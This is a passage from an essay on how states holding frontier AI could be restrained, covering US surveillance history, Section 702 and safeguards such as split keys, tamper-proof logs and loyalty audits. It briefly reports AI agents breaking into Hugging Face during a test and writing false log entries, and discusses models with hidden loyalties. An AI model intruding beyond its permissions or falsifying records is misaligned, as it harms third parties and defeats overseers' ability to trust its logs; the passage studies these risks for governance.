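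These talks have almost nothing in common with the Baruch Plan, since neither country has offered to share ownership of a model, admit inspectors or accept punishment. A closer comparison is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could reach each other quickly. The hotline made it easier for one side to explain an accident before the other responded, though it didn't take away either side's weapons.

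AI makes such accidents more likely. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might reasonably suspect the NSA. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation if the US government knew what had happened and China believed the warning. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

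## What safeguards could bind a state that holds such a system?

Talks between states do little to protect people from their own government. Domestic safeguards work only if someone outside the agency that holds the AI system can stop misuse, or discover it and hold those responsible to account. Forethought recommends written rules of use, audits for secret loyalties, access for several independent bodies and limits in government contracts. A state could also split the power to use the system among several people, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and protect staff who report abuse.

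Governments have little experience applying any of these safeguards to frontier models. But intelligence services have held other powerful technology for decades, and the United States has published unusually detailed accounts of what went wrong.

### How earlier abuses came to light

In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. In response, the Senate set up an inquiry under Senator Frank Church, which published its findings in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters. Under a programme called SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of millions of international telegrams. Under another, called COINTELPRO, the FBI had tried to wreck the lives of people it considered subversive. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther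 King an anonymous letter that he understood as an attempt to make him kill himself.

Church warned in 1975 that a dictator who gained control of the NSA's technology could leave Americans "no place to hide".

Congress created permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, and the attorney general wrote rules for FBI investigations. In 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) required the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretapped people in the United States for intelligence purposes. Abuses continued after these reforms, though the public usually learned of them sooner:

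| Programme | Began | Who exposed it | Public delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | Journalists and the Church Committee, 1975 | 30 years | The NSA ended it; FISA followed |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | Burglars who took files from an FBI office, 1971 | 15 years | The FBI ended it; new rules followed in 1976 |
| Stellar Wind, wiretapping without court orders | 2001 | Journalists, 2005 | 4 years | Congress legalised much of it |
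| Bulk collection of phone records | 2001 | Edward Snowden, 2013 | 12 years | Congress ended it in 2015 |
| FBI searches through an unlogged filter | Unknown | Justice Department reviewers, 2024 | About a year after discovery | The Justice Department switched the filter off |

A burglary, a special inquiry, newspapers and a contractor exposed the four older programmes. The permanent committees knew something about the two that began in 2001, but secrecy prevented them from acting on it. Senator Jay Rockefeller, whom the White House briefed on Stellar Wind in 2003, was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", and locked a copy of the letter in a safe.

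Exposure did not always end the practice either. The Bush administration argued that the president's war powers allowed Stellar Wind. Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Senate that the program clearly violated FISA. After newspapers revealed the program, the administration asked Congress to loosen the law, which it did in 2007 and again in 2008, when it added Section 702 to FISA.

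### The surveillance court and Section 702

The FISA court sits in secret and usually hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications. That count understates the court's scrutiny, because the court often sends an application back instead of rejecting it. In 2013 its presiding judge reported that about 24% of the applications over three months had changed substantially during review.

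Under Section 702, the court approves the agencies' general procedures once a year, and the agencies choose the individual targets, who must be foreigners abroad. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The court can still force the agencies to change their rules. In February 2025 it refused to approve a new programme for collecting intelligence on drug traffickers, because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not explicitly include a stricter legal standard for information about Americans. The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved them in April.

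When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too. The FBI can then search its share of the collection for a particular American without a warrant. The government argues that it has already collected the messages lawfully, and that searching them helps it find threats and warn victims. Critics call this a back door, because the FBI would need a court order to target the same American directly. The official counts of these searches have fallen sharply:

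| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million searches |
| 2022 | About 204,000 searches, using 119,383 different terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 different terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 different terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 different terms |

The later figures count a name or email address once, however often the FBI searched for it, so they are not directly comparable with the 2021 figure, though some of the fall was real. According to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a court opinion of April 2022 counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including some for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general found far fewer violations in 2025, but would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past" (Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025)).

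The count of FBI searches for 2024 is also incomplete, because it leaves out agents' use of a filter that listed everybody in contact with a foreign target and let them open one person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it did not check these uses against the rules either. Justice Department reviewers learned of the filter in August 2024, and the department switched it off in early 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026).

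In March 2026 the court reportedly objected to similar tools at the FBI, the NSA and the CIA. According to The American Prospect (2026), the public knows about this ruling only because *The New York Times* reported it in April. Two senior senators asked the government to publish the ruling within 15 days, but the government had not done so by 22 June (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant" (Homeland Security Newswire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*). That may be true of the searches the FBI logs, but the figure cannot include unrecorded searches.

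AI could make this problem much bigger. The strictest rules apply when an officer searches for an American, but a model could read everything the agencies have collected and report anyone who seemed suspicious without an officer typing a name. Lawyers could dispute whether that was a search, and the agencies would decide first, probably in secret.

#### What happened when the law expired

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008. Talks on extending it had collapsed over President Trump's choice of a housing official, Bill Pulte, as acting director of national intelligence. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was not "a horrific risk" but that Congress had been irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk.

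The surveillance continued because the court's existing orders remain valid until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, now director of national intelligence, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially, though he worried that companies might stop cooperating (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once those orders expire. Two Republican committee chairmen have suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

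Congress had not renewed the law by late November. One Senate bill would require a warrant for searches about Americans, while a House bill would simply extend the old law. More than two dozen groups opposed adding a renewal to the annual defence bill, and warned that AI makes it cheaper for the government to analyse Americans' data (Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*).

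An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a power, but for an AI system it would work only if the system actually stopped on that date.

### Written rules of use

Forethought wants governments to ban partisan uses of their AI systems, and to make sure no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A legislature could put such rules into law, and developers could train the systems to follow them. A provision in the US defence act for 2026, on altering intelligence agencies' models for viewpoint bias, is a small step towards the ban on partisan use.

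Rules like these fail when nobody outside the agency checks compliance. From 2018 to 2024, the law required the FBI to get a court order before reading Section 702 messages about Americans in certain criminal investigations, but Goitein reports that the FBI never complied.

Changing the software was more effective. Until 2022, FBI agents who searched several databases at once also searched the Section 702 data unless they opted out. The FBI then made agents opt in, so they no longer had to remember to exclude the data, and the number of searches fell from as many as 3.4 million to about 204,000. An agency could similarly block an AI system from reading citizens' messages until somebody approved a particular request, but whoever controls the software could remove the restriction.

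### Split authorisation

A state could stop one person from changing the system's settings alone by requiring several people to approve each change. The mathematics for this dates from 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a digital key among several people so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it. For example, the key could be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with five people each knowing a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key. In the version that computers use, two points reveal nothing about the key.

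The five people might be the agency's director, a judge, an independent auditor and a legislator from each of two rival parties. Suppose a plotter has a 20% chance of capturing each of them, by bribery, threats or persuasion, and that these chances are independent. The chance of getting at least three keys is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6%. Requiring more keys makes capture harder but also makes it more likely that a legitimate request will fail. If each person is available 90% of the time, the trade-off looks like this:

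| Keys needed out of five | Chance that a plotter gets enough | Chance that enough people are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 6% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

These figures assume that the keyholders are independent of one another. If all five answer to one leader, a plotter who captures the leader gets every key, so the chance returns to 20%. The chance is the same if only three answer to him, because three keys are enough. If two answer to him and the other three are independent, it is about 10%. If the leader himself wants to misuse the system, he needs only three loyal appointees among the keyholders.

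Stellar Wind had something like a second key, because the attorney general certified that each renewal was lawful. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to sign. President Bush renewed the programme anyway with his White House lawyer's signature, and changed it only after Comey and the FBI director prepared to resign. A cryptographic lock that required Comey's approval would have kept the programme from running without it, at least until Bush replaced him.

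A lock that needs three people to open it would have to cover every sensitive use of the model, including retraining. If they only unlocked the weights once, they would have no control over what happened next. The lock would also have to be built into the machines that run the model, because otherwise an agency could ignore it by using an unlocked copy elsewhere.

The main drawback of splitting control among several people is delay. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, splits control of an important security key among people who travel to periodic ceremonies. It had to postpone one in February 2020 because a safe would not open. The wait of a few days did little harm, but a similar delay during a cyberattack could be disastrous. Splitting control could also cause deadlock, since any three of the people who share it can block a request, and the politicians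 among them might demand something in return for their consent.

In an emergency, FISA lets the attorney general start surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. An AI system could have a similar exception that needed only two keys and expired automatically. But the plotter in the example has a 26% chance of getting two keys, so he would have a strong reason to declare an emergency.

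### Tamper-proof logs

A log lets outsiders check afterwards who used the system, for what, and with whose approval. To make secret changes detectable, a computer can calculate a short fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody alters an old entry, every fingerprint after it changes. A court or legislature that received the latest fingerprint every day could detect the change without seeing the secret entries.

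This proves that nobody changed the log afterwards, but not that the log was complete or true to begin with. The FBI's filter left gaps in the record without anyone falsifying an entry. An AI agent might also write a false entry, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The machine that runs the model should therefore write the log, and neither the model nor its users should be able to edit it.

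Somebody also has to read the log. GAO (2026), the auditing office of Congress, found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of its rules on assessments, a type of early inquiry. The FBI said that this probably misses some violations, but it had not examined whether other tools could find them. AI could help by reading every entry, whereas human auditors can manage only a sample. Auditors would need a different model from the one they were checking, so that the two would be less likely to share a hidden loyalty.

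### Audits for secret loyalties

Forethought wants auditors to examine the model itself, its training data and the code that trained it. Access to the weights and training data seems to matter a great deal. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, the only team that failed to find the model's hidden aim was the one without that access.

A clean audit should reduce suspicion that a model has a secret loyalty, but not end it. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the model has one, and that an audit would find it 75% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still about 1%. A second clean audit would reduce it to about 0.3% if the two audits' errors were independent, but teams using the same methods would tend to miss the same things.

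The agency could also pass the audit with one model and then use another. Auditors can take a fingerprint of the weights and check later that the agency is still running the same file. But any retraining changes the fingerprint, so an agency that updated its model weekly would need a new audit each time. Auditors would probably check only the changes, and a saboteur could build in a hidden loyalty gradually over several updates.

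Forethought also warns that a developer far ahead of its overseers may be able to hide a loyalty from them. The auditors therefore need tools about as good as the developer's, which is one reason to give other branches of government access to the best models.

### Access for several branches of government

If only the executive has a frontier model, legislators and judges have to assess how it uses the model with weaker tools. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in both the legislature and the executive, and sharing powerful AI with several independent bodies. Congress's auditors could use a frontier model to search an agency's logs for illegal surveillance. A legislator in Rockefeller's position could ask a model cleared to handle a secret programme to explain it, if the rules barred him from consulting a human adviser.

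Rockefeller had no lawful way to tell the public what he knew, so access alone would not have solved his problem. A committee that oversees AI would need the power to publish a warning, or at least to cut off funding. A legislature whose majority supports the leader may not want to use that power.

Every additional copy of a model's weights gives foreign spies another target. Congress could avoid some of this risk by using the model on secure machines without receiving the weights, as long as the agency it oversees did not run those machines. Forethought also proposes that armies buy AI from several providers, so that one hidden loyalty could not affect every system. This would offer less protection if the providers trained their models on the same poisoned data.

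### Whistleblowers

Staff can report abuses that were not logged or that auditors never saw. Under a 1998 US law, intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to Congress.

In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival, Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general then told the committees that the complaint existed, and Congress received it in late September. The route worked only because the inspector general insisted on it even though he could lose his job, and Trump dismissed him the following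 April.

Recent laws and bills to protect AI whistleblowers mostly concern companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars large developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers more widely. These measures could help expose a secret loyalty that a developer's executives had ordered. They would do much less for an NSA analyst who saw a colleague use a model to spy on a judge, because the analyst could go to prison for telling a newspaper about a secret programme.

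Whistleblowing also depends on people knowing what an agency is doing. An agency that replaced most of its analysts with AI would have fewer witnesses, so a law could require it to keep some people involved in any operation directed at the country's own citizens.

### Contract limits

Forethought counts technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone. This safeguard works only while the AI company runs the model. Once the state runs it, as the Pentagon did with Claude, the company has only the state's promise to follow the terms.

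Intelligence services have good reasons to want the model on their own machines, where a company cannot see their targets or switch the system off during an operation. One compromise would let a court switch it off instead, but that again requires machines that someone other than the agency can control.

A state can also switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it signed with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic. So one company's limits bind the state only while other companies' models are much worse or those companies insist on the same limits. A law could require those limits in every government contract, and then no company would lose business by asking for them.

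### Which safeguards would survive?

The ratings below are judgements about how well each safeguard would hold up under secrecy, in an emergency and against a leader who wanted to escape it.

| Safeguard | Secrecy | Emergency | Hostile leader | Could it start after a seizure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Poor without outside checks | Poor | Poor | Yes, on paper |
| Split authorisation | Good | Fair | Good until he controls enough keys | Very unlikely |
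| Tamper-proof logs | Good if outsiders hold the fingerprints | Good | Fair, since they record abuse but do not stop it | Only for later uses |
| Loyalty audits | Fair | Poor, because they take time | Poor if he picks the auditors | Only if the agency allows it |
| Access for other branches | Fair | Fair | Good while they are independent | Possibly |
| Whistleblower protection | Fair | Fair | Fair while he still needs people | Yes |
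| Contract limits | Poor once the state runs the model | Poor | Poor | No |

Watchdogs inside the executive are the easiest for a president to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, citing changing priorities. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice, but did not reinstate them. The AI system's key holders and auditors would be safer if different institutions appointed them and the president could not dismiss them.

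Courts are harder to capture but slow. Police arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a New York resident, in 2011. A federal judge found that the FBI's warrantless searches for his messages had violated the Constitution, but the ruling did not become public until January 2025 (The Intercept, 2025), and he remained in prison. An agency can copy a model in about a day. If the keys, the independent log and the lock on retraining are not in the machines before then, a court can order the agency to add them, but the agency may already have another copy elsewhere.

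Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to accept such limits early, before they know who will control the strongest systems. American politicians do not always reason this way. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat expected to lead the House intelligence committee from January, urged Republicans to renew Section 702 before his own party took over, warning that a Democratic Congress would pass "a very different 702".
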